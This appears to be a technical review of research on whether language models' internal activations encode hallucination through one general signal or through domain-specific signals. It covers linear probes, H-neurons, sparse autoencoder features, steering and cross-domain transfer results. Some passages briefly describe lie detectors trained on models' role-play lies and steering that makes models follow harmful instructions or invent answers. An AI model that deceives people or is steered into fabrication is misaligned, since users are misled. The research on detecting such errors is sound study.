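# Whether language models encode hallucination as a domain-organised representation of uncertainty

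## What is being looked for inside the model, and how

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give fluent, confident answers that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. A model's activations, the numbers it computes while answering, often differ between right and wrong answers, and a simple classifier can use this difference to flag answers that are probably wrong. Researchers disagree about whether the difference is the same in every subject or whether law, biology and computer code each have their own.

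Suppose a user asks a model in which year a minor novelist won a prize, and the model gives the wrong year without hedging. The user then shows it a passage from a court opinion and asks which of several statements gives the holding of a cited case, that is, the rule on which the court decided it. The model picks the wrong statement, again without hedging. Anyone with access to the model's weights can record the activations behind both answers and check whether they share a pattern that is absent when the model is right. If so, a detector built on trivia, for which answer keys are plentiful, would also catch false claims about case law. Otherwise, each field needs its own labelled examples and detector.

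### Hallucination, uncertainty and domain

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucinations to training and grading that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

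The studies use different rules to label answers. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept only the questions the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) compared the model's answer with the benchmark's answer key, so a wrong sentiment label on a sentence of financial news counts as a hallucination, just as an invented date does. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) followed the ten-sample rule but scored explicit refusals as incorrect, so a question the model declined ten times would count as a hallucination. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) used ready-made factual and hallucinated texts, so its hallucination activations come from a model reading a falsehood, which may differ from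 those of a model producing one.

Uncertainty is a separate property from being wrong. Semantic uncertainty is how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when the same question is sampled repeatedly, and it is high for the birthday answers. Verbal uncertainty is how much doubt the wording expresses, and a bare date expresses none. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) sorts answers by whether they are correct or incorrect and confident or uncertain, because models can be uncertain but correct, or confident but wrong. A signal that predicts errors might therefore track uncertainty or something else that is correlated with errors.

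A domain is a subject, such as biology or law. A task format is what the model has to do with the question, such as answer freely, choose from a list, label a sentence or work out a sum. A dataset is a collection of questions with its own phrasing, typical length and answer key. The novelist question and the court question differ in all three, as do the questions in most comparisons in the literature. Vaddi and Vaddi used one dataset for each of six domains. General knowledge was represented by TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and law by CaseHOLD, which asks for the holding of a case. The finance task was to classify the sentiment of sentences, and the code task was to spot security vulnerabilities. When a detector trained on TriviaQA fails on CaseHOLD, the difference in domain, format or dataset could be the reason. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof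 and colleagues, 2025) compares seven datasets and has a similar problem, since its biology questions come from a single dataset and its mathematics questions also require calculation. Gao and colleagues changed less when they moved from TriviaQA to BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, because both call for free answers.

Although a changed prompt format can make a signal look specific to one domain, keeping the format fixed can make it look general. *Rift* (2026) describes a lie detector trained on a small model's false answers about one subject (geography, science or history). It separated lies from honest answers perfectly in the other two subjects, but the lies shared a prompt template, and the detector may have picked up the template. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that a classifier that tells well-known entities from fabricated ones transfers well between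 cities, writers, musicians and athletes, but it also raises a caveat about templates.

### Where a signal could sit

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update, with normalisation left out, as

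$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. Attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward network (MLP) works on each token's vector separately. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models Azizian and colleagues studied, the vector has 3,584 entries.

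The feed-forward network expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each and projects the result back into the stream. Each of those numbers is the activation of one neuron. Gemma 3 4B, which Cavus and colleagues tested, has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, or 348,160 neurons. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, a single neuron can represent a concept. But many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret individually.

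No operation treats the entries of the residual stream individually in that way, so a property there can lie along any line through the space, mixing all the entries. Such a line is called a direction. For a direction $\phi$, the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the property is present in $h$. The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation over right answers from the average over wrong answers.

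A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers another way to divide up the same space. It is a small extra network that researchers train to rebuild an activation vector $h$ out of a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Its training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $z$ lists how active each dictionary entry is, $D$ turns the list back into an activation vector, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using many entries. Each entry is an SAE feature. The autoencoder needs no labels, so researchers must check afterwards which features are active on wrong answers. A direction found by subtracting averages uses labels from the start.

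Whether a study examines neurons or the residual stream matters for the dispute about domains. Each neuron adds a fixed direction, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Different neurons could therefore contribute to the same direction, so two domains with no selected neurons in common might still share a signal in the stream.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label, usually whether the answer is wrong. The usual choice is logistic regression:

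$$p = \Pr(\text{wrong} \mid x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The vector $x$ may be the residual stream at one layer, or a list with one or more numbers for every neuron in the model. The probe has one weight in $\theta$ for each entry of $x$, plus a constant $b$. Training on $N$ labelled answers, with $y_i = 1$ for a wrong one and $y_i = 0$ for a right one, minimises

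$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \text{penalty}(\theta)$$

Azizian and colleagues give the positive label to right answers, which reverses the signs of the weights and changes nothing else.

The penalty is needed because $x$ often has far more entries than there are examples. With 348,160 neurons and a couple of thousand answers, an unpenalised probe could fit the labels by chance. The L1 penalty is $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$ and the L2 penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j\theta_j^2$. The L2 penalty pulls each weight toward zero with strength $\lambda|\theta_j|$, which fades as the weight shrinks, so weights get small but rarely reach zero. The L1 penalty pulls with strength $\lambda$ however small the weight is, so a neuron that improves the fit by less than $\lambda$ per unit of weight gets a weight of exactly zero. Gao and colleagues used an L1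 probe to pick out under 0.1% of a model's neurons, which they call H-neurons.

Correlated neurons make such a list harder to interpret. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the best fit needs a combined weight of 1. The L1 penalty is $\lambda$ whether one neuron takes all the weight or the two split it evenly. The L2 penalty is $\lambda/2$ if one neuron takes all the weight and $\lambda/4$ if they split it. So L2 spreads the weight over both neurons, whereas under L1 the neuron that is kept depends on small accidents of the data. Correlated neurons are common in practice. Across three datasets, Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 neurons an L1 probe selected in Gemma 3 4B had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron it had left out. The selected neurons do predict errors, but other neurons could have predicted them about as well.

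Researchers compare two sets of selected neurons by their Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. In one comparison by Cavus and colleagues, the trivia probe selected 10 neurons and the biomedical probe 8, with 4 in common, which gives 4/14, or about 0.29. This is far above chance, since two random sets of these sizes drawn from 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one.

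### Scoring a probe

The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one. Suppose a probe scores three wrong answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two right answers 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

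An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks answers backwards. Reversing the sign of every score would turn an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8, so the activations do carry information about errors. Vaddi and Vaddi found AUROCs well below 0.5 for some pairs of domains.

AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. If moving from trivia to law raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but a fixed cut-off would start to flag right answers as wrong, and accuracy would fall. Gao and colleagues mostly report accuracy, on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, while Vaddi and Vaddi report AUROC, so 70% in the first study and 0.70 in the second are not equivalent.

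Simple probes score well on this measure. Lee and colleagues' L2 probe averaged 0.952 across three models of about 7 billion parameters and three datasets, as good as or better than twelve more elaborate designs. Azizian and colleagues found that replacing L2 with L1 did not make detection worse. Both results come from training and testing on the same dataset. The relevant test for the dispute is transfer, which means training the probe on one dataset or domain and scoring it on another.

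### Ablation and steering

A good probe score shows that information about errors is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this gap to training the probe separately, on the frozen activations of an already trained model, without reference to how the model produces its output. Later layers may never use the information. The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with errors. For instance, questions about obscure people could produce both more errors and a recognisable pattern for rare names. A flexible enough probe can even memorise its training examples, which researchers check for by retraining it on random labels and seeing how much of the score remains.

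To find out whether the model uses a signal, researchers change the signal and watch the output. Ablation removes it. For a neuron, that means setting its activation to zero. For a direction $w$, it means subtracting the part of the activation vector that lies along $w$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

Steering changes the signal without necessarily removing it. While the model runs, researchers either add a multiple of a direction, $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, or multiply the activations of chosen neurons by a factor $\alpha$. Gao and colleagues varied this factor from 0 (ablation) to 3, with 1 leaving the activations unchanged. A fair test also applies the same change to randomly chosen neurons, since almost any disturbance could shift the answers a little.

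These methods have limits too. If ablating some neurons changes nothing, other neurons that carry the same information may have compensated. If steering changes the answers, the added vector may be affecting several features at once. Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence but warn that it does not explain the mechanism.

### Three views and what they predict

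The general view is that one signal marks hallucination in every subject. Gao and colleagues argue for this using H-neurons found on trivia. The domain view is that each kind of knowledge has its own neurons or directions that mark errors. Vaddi and Vaddi argue for this based on neurons, and Azizian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about tasks based on the residual stream. The mixed view is that some directions are informative in every domain and others in only one or a few. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* with evidence from true and false statements and from lying.

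The table sets out what each view predicts for two domains, A and B.

| View | Probe trained on A, tested on B | Neurons selected on A and on B | Ablating A's neurons, testing on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | AUROC close to that of a probe trained on B | Large overlap | Errors in B change about as much as errors in A |
| Domain | AUROC near 0.5, sometimes below it | Little or no overlap | Errors in A change, errors in B do not |
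| Mixed | Anywhere from poor to good, depending on the pair | A shared core, with many neurons particular to each domain | Ablating the core changes both; ablating the rest changes A only |

The table makes the predictions look more distinct than they are. Correlated neurons can lower the overlap even if the general view is right, because two L1 probes may pick different neurons that do the same job. Poor transfer fits the mixed view as well as the domain view, since a probe trained only on A may put most of its weight on directions that work only in A. Ablation could separate the views more cleanly, but only if it changes the errors in A. If it changes errors in neither domain, either the neurons were not driving errors or other neurons compensated for their loss, and the result favours none of the three views.

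## The view that one general signal marks hallucination

Hallucinations in different subjects may have a common cause. A model that invents the manufacturer of a drug and a model that invents the year of a literary prize both lack a fact and answer anyway. If the tendency to answer anyway has its own representation, that representation should be active whatever the question is about. Gao and colleagues hold this view and think H-neurons encode a general disposition to comply with requests, partly because amplifying these neurons also made models more willing to accept false premises and follow harmful instructions. As evidence that the signal is shared across subjects, they report that neurons found on trivia also predict errors about biomedicine.

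### Earlier evidence from true and false statements

Researchers first looked for a general signal of truth. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations while it read affirmative statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and it classified other affirmative statements well. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that it failed on statements containing "not", and concluded that it had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposes instead that a general truth direction exists, and that the classifier failed because it had mixed this direction with a second one.

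They fed LLaMA3-8B statements on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary, in affirmative and negated form. They then approximated the activation for statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

$$\hat a_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the dataset, $\tau_{ij}$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p_i$ is $+1$ for affirmative datasets and $-1$ for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both forms. The direction $t_P$ reverses when the statement contains "not".

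Going from false to true therefore shifts the activation by $2(t_G+t_P)$ in affirmative statements and by $2(t_G-t_P)$ in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will point roughly along $t_G+t_P$. On negated statements, the shift along that line is proportional to

$$(t_G+t_P)^\top(t_G-t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2$$

which is near zero if the two vectors are about equally long. The probe then fails on negated statements even though a direction that works for both is available.

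When the training data included both forms, logistic regression reached 94.6% accuracy on a topic left out of training. Bürger and colleagues' own classifier, which uses $t_G$, did about as well on new topics. In role-play scenarios, such as one where an estate agent has a reason to hide termites, it separated the model's lies from its truthful replies with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Bürger and colleagues found the same two directions in Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral models.

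This supports a general representation of truth, though not necessarily of hallucination, since the training statements were ones the model read and the scenario encouraged the role-play lies. The representation was also not purely general. When Bürger and colleagues removed $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations, a probe could still tell true statements about cities from false ones, but it failed on other topics. They concluded that topic-specific features also correlate with truth.

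Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tried a much wider range of training data. They first trained a logistic regression probe only on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. In LLaMA2-7B-chat, it scored 82.3% on TruthfulQA but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight. The tasks in those eight (answering questions from memory, summarising and completing sentences) were all absent from the training data. Average accuracy rose to about 70%, and to 77% in Mistral 7B.

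Using a greater variety of datasets mattered more than using more examples from each, and ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. One plausible reason is that cues peculiar to one dataset do not help on the others, so a probe that must fit them all puts more weight on whatever they share. The shared cues did not account for everything, since logistic regression improved from 69.2% to 79.1% when Liu and colleagues added training examples from the test datasets. More than half of that gain came from the two summarisation datasets, while accuracy on TriviaQA rose by only three points. The wrong answers also came mostly from incorrect multiple-choice options or falsehoods written by GPT models, not from the model itself.

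### How Gao and colleagues find H-neurons

Gao and colleagues used the model's own mistakes on TriviaQA, sampling ten answers to each question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time, leaving out those on which it admitted ignorance. This filter removes errors that come from chance in sampling, but it does not require the ten wrong answers to agree, so a question passes even if the model gives ten different wrong dates.

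GPT-4o then marked the answer tokens, the words in each response that state the fact. Opening words such as "The answer is" give little information about whether the fact is right, so averaging over them would weaken the signal.

The next step measures how much each neuron contributes. A large activation can have little effect if the weights that carry it into the residual stream are small. Gao and colleagues therefore use a score from earlier work called CETT. For an input $x_t$ at token $t$, the feed-forward network computes

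$$z_t = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x_t)\odot W_{\mathrm{up}}x_t, \qquad h_t = W_{\mathrm{down}}z_t$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, $z_{j,t}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $h_t$ is the layer's output. Setting every activation except that of neuron $j$ to zero leaves the neuron's own output vector, $h_t^{(j)}$. The score is

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\|h_t^{(j)}\|_2}{\|h_t\|_2}$$

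If a neuron's output vector has length 0.3 and the layer's total output has length 6, the neuron's score is 0.05. Gao and colleagues describe this ratio as the neuron's fraction of the information flow. That is only roughly right, because neurons' outputs partly cancel, so the scores in a layer can add up to much more than 1. The score also doesn't depend on sign, so a neuron gets the same score for pushing the stream equally hard in either direction.

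For every response, they average each neuron's score over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens. This gives two lists of scores per response. Only the answer-token list from a hallucinated response gets the label 1. The answer-token list from a correct response gets 0, which discourages the probe from choosing neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact. The lists from other tokens also get 0, which discourages it from choosing neurons involved in wording. (The formula printed in *H-Neurons* has the labels for answer tokens the other way round, but the surrounding text and the rest of the method require this version.)

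Finally, they fit an L1 probe to these lists and kept the neurons with positive weight. To set the penalty strength, they added the probe's accuracy on unseen examples to the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed, and chose the setting with the highest sum. A weaker penalty would have included neurons that the model needs for ordinary language. In Gemma 3 4B, they kept 0.10 neurons per thousand, about 35 in all.

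### Detection on trivia, biomedicine and invented entities

To test the probes, Gao and colleagues sampled one answer per question and built sets with equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful responses. They used two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ-Open, with answers from Wikipedia), and the biomedical dataset BioASQ. They also wrote questions about things that do not exist, such as who makes a medicine with a made-up name. For comparison, they trained a probe on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

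The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the random-neuron probe in brackets. All the probes learned from TriviaQA alone.

| Model | H-neurons per thousand | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.01 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
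| Gemma 3 4B | 0.10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

H-neurons beat random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons. On BioASQ they reach 66.0 to 75.5%, against 52.8 to 66.9% for random neurons. The two middle columns matter most for the general view, because in five of the six models the probe did better on biomedical questions than on NQ-Open. In those five, moving from trivia to biomedicine lowered its performance no more than moving to another set of general-knowledge questions, which is hard to explain if biomedical errors have a signal of their own.

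In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe on randomly chosen neurons reached 66.9% on BioASQ after training only on trivia. Some transferable information about errors is therefore spread well beyond the H-neurons, which fits Cavus and colleagues' finding of correlated neurons outside the selected set.

The table includes no probe trained on BioASQ, so it can't show how much was lost in transfer. Such a probe might have scored 76% on biomedical questions, which would mean almost nothing was lost, or 90%, which would mean much of the biomedical signal was missed.

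The invented entities are a less clean test than the high scores suggest. These questions have no true answer, so the faithful responses are presumably those where the model declines to answer or questions the premise. Telling a refusal from a confident invention is probably easier than telling a right answer from a wrong one. In Mistral 7B, random neurons were enough to separate faithful responses from invented ones 80.9% of the time.

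The probe failed this test on Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 43.1%. With equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated responses, this means it flagged the faithful ones about 14 percentage points more often. A badly placed cut-off would not explain this if the probe ranked responses well, since flagging all or none of them would still score 50%. For this model, the pattern that marked wrong answers to trivia was slightly reversed on invented entities. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons capture general patterns of hallucination, but for this kind of error the conclusion holds in five of the six models.

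### The same neurons before fine-tuning

Companies make chatbots by training a base model to predict the next token of text, then training it further to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues found their H-neurons in the instruction-tuned models and applied the same probes, without retraining, to the corresponding base models. They reported AUROC instead of accuracy because fine-tuning can change the size of activations. The probes did much better than chance in all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, with AUROCs above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the Mistral models.

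They also compared the neurons' input and output weights before and after tuning. H-neurons had generally changed less than other neurons. On a scale from 0 for the neuron that changed most to 1 for the neuron that changed least, H-neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral Small and above 0.58 in each of the Gemma and Llama models.

Gao and colleagues infer that the signal originates in the prediction of text. Pre-training rewards a fluent continuation whether it is true or false, so a model without the relevant fact still has to produce something plausible. That pressure is the same in every subject, which is a reason to expect a common mechanism, but not a strong one. Pre-training also teaches a model biology and law, and it could just as well produce a different error signal for each.

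### Known and unknown entities

Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), outside this line of work, also supports the view. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features that distinguish entities (named things such as films or people) that a model can recall facts about from those it cannot. They took basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata, a public database, and had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

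For each feature they recorded how often it was active at the last token of the entity's name, and computed

$$s^{\mathrm{known}} = f^{\mathrm{known}} - f^{\mathrm{unknown}}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of entities on which the feature is active. The score for unknown entities is the reverse. They calculated the scores separately for players, films, songs and cities, and ranked features by their lowest score across the four. A feature that scores 0.8 on three types and 0.1 on the other therefore loses to one that scores 0.5 on all of them.

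The best features were in the middle layers and distinguished known from unknown entities of all four types. The known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues then tested such features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity feature on 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13.4%.

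Ferrando and colleagues found that, on ordinary web text, the correlation between such a feature's activity and the probability of the token was never above 0.07. This is evidence against the idea that these features only track how predictable the words of a name are, which could be a concern because the next word of a famous title is easy to guess.

They also used the features to steer the chat models, which sometimes refuse questions about unfamiliar subjects, although the autoencoders came from the base models. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse almost all of a set of 100 questions, for all four types. Removing this direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream cut refusals sharply. Since the questions concerned unknown entities, a model that stops refusing them will mostly make up its answers.

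Adding the known-entity direction had a weaker effect, reducing refusals slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. It could still cause hallucination in individual cases. When asked about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer without steering but gave a date of birth with it. The steering in these experiments was strong, with added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream in the Gemma models, so Ferrando and colleagues compared it with steering along ten random features.

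Part of the mechanism involves attention heads, the units that carry out attention in each layer. In later layers, some heads copy facts from the entity's last token to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Adding the unknown-entity direction makes these heads attend less to the entity, and adding the known-entity direction makes them attend more. The unknown-entity direction reduced attention more than random features did in nine of ten comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 9B it did so in only one of ten, although the next-best feature did so in nine.

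A model can recognise a film and still get its director wrong, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that separate correct from incorrect answers, leaving out refusals. They measured the residual stream just before the answer began, and again favoured features that worked across entity types. The best feature in Gemma 2B, an earlier model, had an AUROC of 0.73 on films, songs and cities (the model refused nearly all the questions about players). In web text, the same feature is active in passages about things that are unknown or undisclosed, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. A feature that detects errors moderately well across three entity types is decent evidence for a shared signal.

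But Ferrando and colleagues chose the features because they were general, so the features' success does not rule out specific ones. Their layer-by-layer analysis suggests that more specialised features appear in the early layers. They also warn that this form of self-knowledge may be limited to recalling facts, in which case we could learn little from it about errors in reasoning.

### One direction for unsupported summaries

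A model can also hallucinate about a text it has been given. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) studied sentences that contradict the preceding text or lack support in it. A GPT-4.1 model rewrote one sentence in the summary of a news article, either accurately or with an invented detail. Another language model then read the article and the summary, and an L2 probe on its residual stream at the final full stop predicted whether the rewritten sentence was accurate.

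With Gemma 2 9B, the probe reached an F1 of 0.99 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and 0.97 on XSum, a set of BBC articles. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated sentences that the probe flags. A probe trained on one set scored almost as well on the other, while a detector based on word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42. The same three feed-forward layers dominated the probe's score on the news sets and on a set of invented stories.

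Adding the direction to Gemma 2 2B as it wrote summaries changed how often it hallucinated. At the strongest positive setting, GPT-4.1 judged that 86% of the summaries contained a hallucination. At the strongest negative setting, 35% did, but 84% of the summaries had become repetitive. O'Neill and colleagues also ran their probe over a million passages of unrelated text, and the lowest-scoring passages were full of repetition. This suggests that the direction may partly separate new material from repeated material. An invented detail is new to the article, so such a direction would detect it without representing whether it is true.

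The invented stories, which O'Neill and colleagues call ContraTales, are harder for a detector of that kind because they end in a logical contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut. The probe for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.75 on them, even though its training examples came from the same set, and the probe for the 27B model scored 0.84. If half the endings are contradictory, a detector that flags every ending scores 0.67. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that errors written by GPT models may carry telltale patterns, and that they did not test claims that require knowledge from outside the text.

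### How far apart the domains are

These studies use "domain" for shifts of quite different sizes. O'Neill and colleagues call the move from CNN and Daily Mail articles to BBC articles a transfer across domains, but both sets are news, and the same family of models wrote the errors under the same instructions. The sets differ mainly in house style and summary length. Success on this transfer is almost no evidence about whether a detector built on news would work on medical records.

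Players, films, songs and cities differ more in content. But every question Ferrando and colleagues used is about an attribute of a named thing, in nearly the same words, and they chose their features using all four types. A stricter test would be to choose the features on three types and measure them on the fourth. Bürger and colleagues ran this kind of test on their six topics, but most of their statements follow simple templates about well-known facts.

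Transfer from TriviaQA to BioASQ is the best evidence that a signal learned in one field of knowledge works in another, because the two datasets differ in subject, terminology and the literature behind the answers. The kind of task stays the same, however, since both call for short free-form answers. Liu and colleagues went further and tested on tasks absent from training, where accuracy was about 70%. That is above chance but well below what a probe achieves with examples from the target dataset.

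None of these tests covers law, finance or computer code. Vaddi and Vaddi tested H-neuron probes on six domains, including these three, and found that average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains.

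## The view that the signal is organised by domain

A model's knowledge of case law and its knowledge of biology may be stored in different neurons. If so, failing to recall the holding of a case could produce a different internal signal from failing to recall what a gene does, and a detector trained on one kind of error would miss the other. Most of the evidence for this view comes from probes that do well on new questions from the dataset they were trained on and badly on questions from other datasets.

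### Six domains tested against each other

Vaddi and Vaddi moved their probes between much more distant domains than Gao and colleagues, who went from trivia to biomedicine. They asked five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. These were TriviaQA, CaseHOLD, the finance and code tasks, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and ETHICS (moral judgements about everyday situations).

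For each model and domain, they scored every neuron's contribution, trained an L1 probe on the scores and tested that probe on all six domains. The results fill a six-by-six table, in which $T_{ij}$ is the AUROC of a probe trained on domain $i$ and tested on domain $j$. On the diagonal, the test questions are new but come from the training domain. The transfer gap is the average on the diagonal minus the average everywhere else:

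$$\Delta = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}T_{ii} \;-\; \frac{1}{D(D-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}T_{ij}, \qquad D = 6$$

A gap of zero would mean that a probe from another domain does as well as a local one. The table gives the AUROCs averaged over the five models.

| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
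| Law | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morality | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The diagonal averages 0.783 and the other cells average 0.563, a gap of 0.220. Vaddi and Vaddi shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times, and fewer than one shuffle in a thousand gave a gap this large.

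They describe the drop as a loss of about 28% of the probe's discriminative power, which is 0.220 divided by 0.783. This understates the loss, because a probe with no information scores 0.5, not 0. The probes score 0.283 above chance in the domain they were trained on and 0.063 above chance in other domains, so they lose about 78% of their advantage over guessing.

The share that survives varies a good deal between models:

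| Model | Within domain | Across domains | Gap | Share of above-chance AUROC kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.764 | 0.604 | 0.160 | 39% |
| Nemotron Mini 4B | 0.758 | 0.560 | 0.198 | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.778 | 0.577 | 0.201 | 28% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.811 | 0.564 | 0.247 | 20% |
| Phi 3.5 mini (3.8B) | 0.806 | 0.512 | 0.294 | 4% |

Five models are too few to separate the effect of size from differences in architecture and training. The largest model has the smallest gap, which might suggest that bigger models develop more general signals, but the second-largest, Mistral 7B, has a bigger gap than Qwen 2.5 3B and Nemotron Mini 4B. Vaddi and Vaddi tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, whereas Gao and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion.

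Both studies include Mistral 7B v0.3 and Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model does not explain why their conclusions differ. But they share no pair of domains. The transfer from trivia to biomedicine that Gao and colleagues report could be real even if transfer from trivia to law mostly fails.

### Exceptions to the pattern

Law and science are the clearest case of partial transfer. A probe trained on law averages 0.698 on science, and one trained on science averages 0.722 on law. In Mistral 7B the figures are 0.873 and 0.845, close to the 0.929 and 0.862 of the local probes. Mistral raises the averages, but without it they are still about 0.65 and 0.69, well above the 0.563 that is typical across domains.

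Code is the outlier in the other direction. Probes trained on code average 0.507 on other domains, and probes trained on other domains average 0.515 on code. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that code involves the most distinct pathways, but there may have been little to transfer, since the code probes average only 0.585 even on code, and the one for Llama 3.1 8B is indistinguishable from guessing. Leaving code out makes little difference to the overall result. The gap grows slightly, to 0.234, and the share of above-chance performance that survives transfer rises from 22% to 28%.

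Across the five models, 42 of the 150 transfers have an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than chance. In Phi 3.5 mini, the law probe scored 0.256 on 192 answers about moral judgements, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. Neurons that were more active on wrong answers about law must have been more active on right answers about morality. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that a single neuron may take part in several unrelated computations, helping in one domain and hindering in another.

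The lowest score, 0.210, comes from testing Nemotron's code probe on morality. That probe scored only 0.563 on code. It barely tracks errors in its own domain but ranks moral judgements strongly backwards, so it has probably learned something other than error, such as which of two possible answers the model is about to give.

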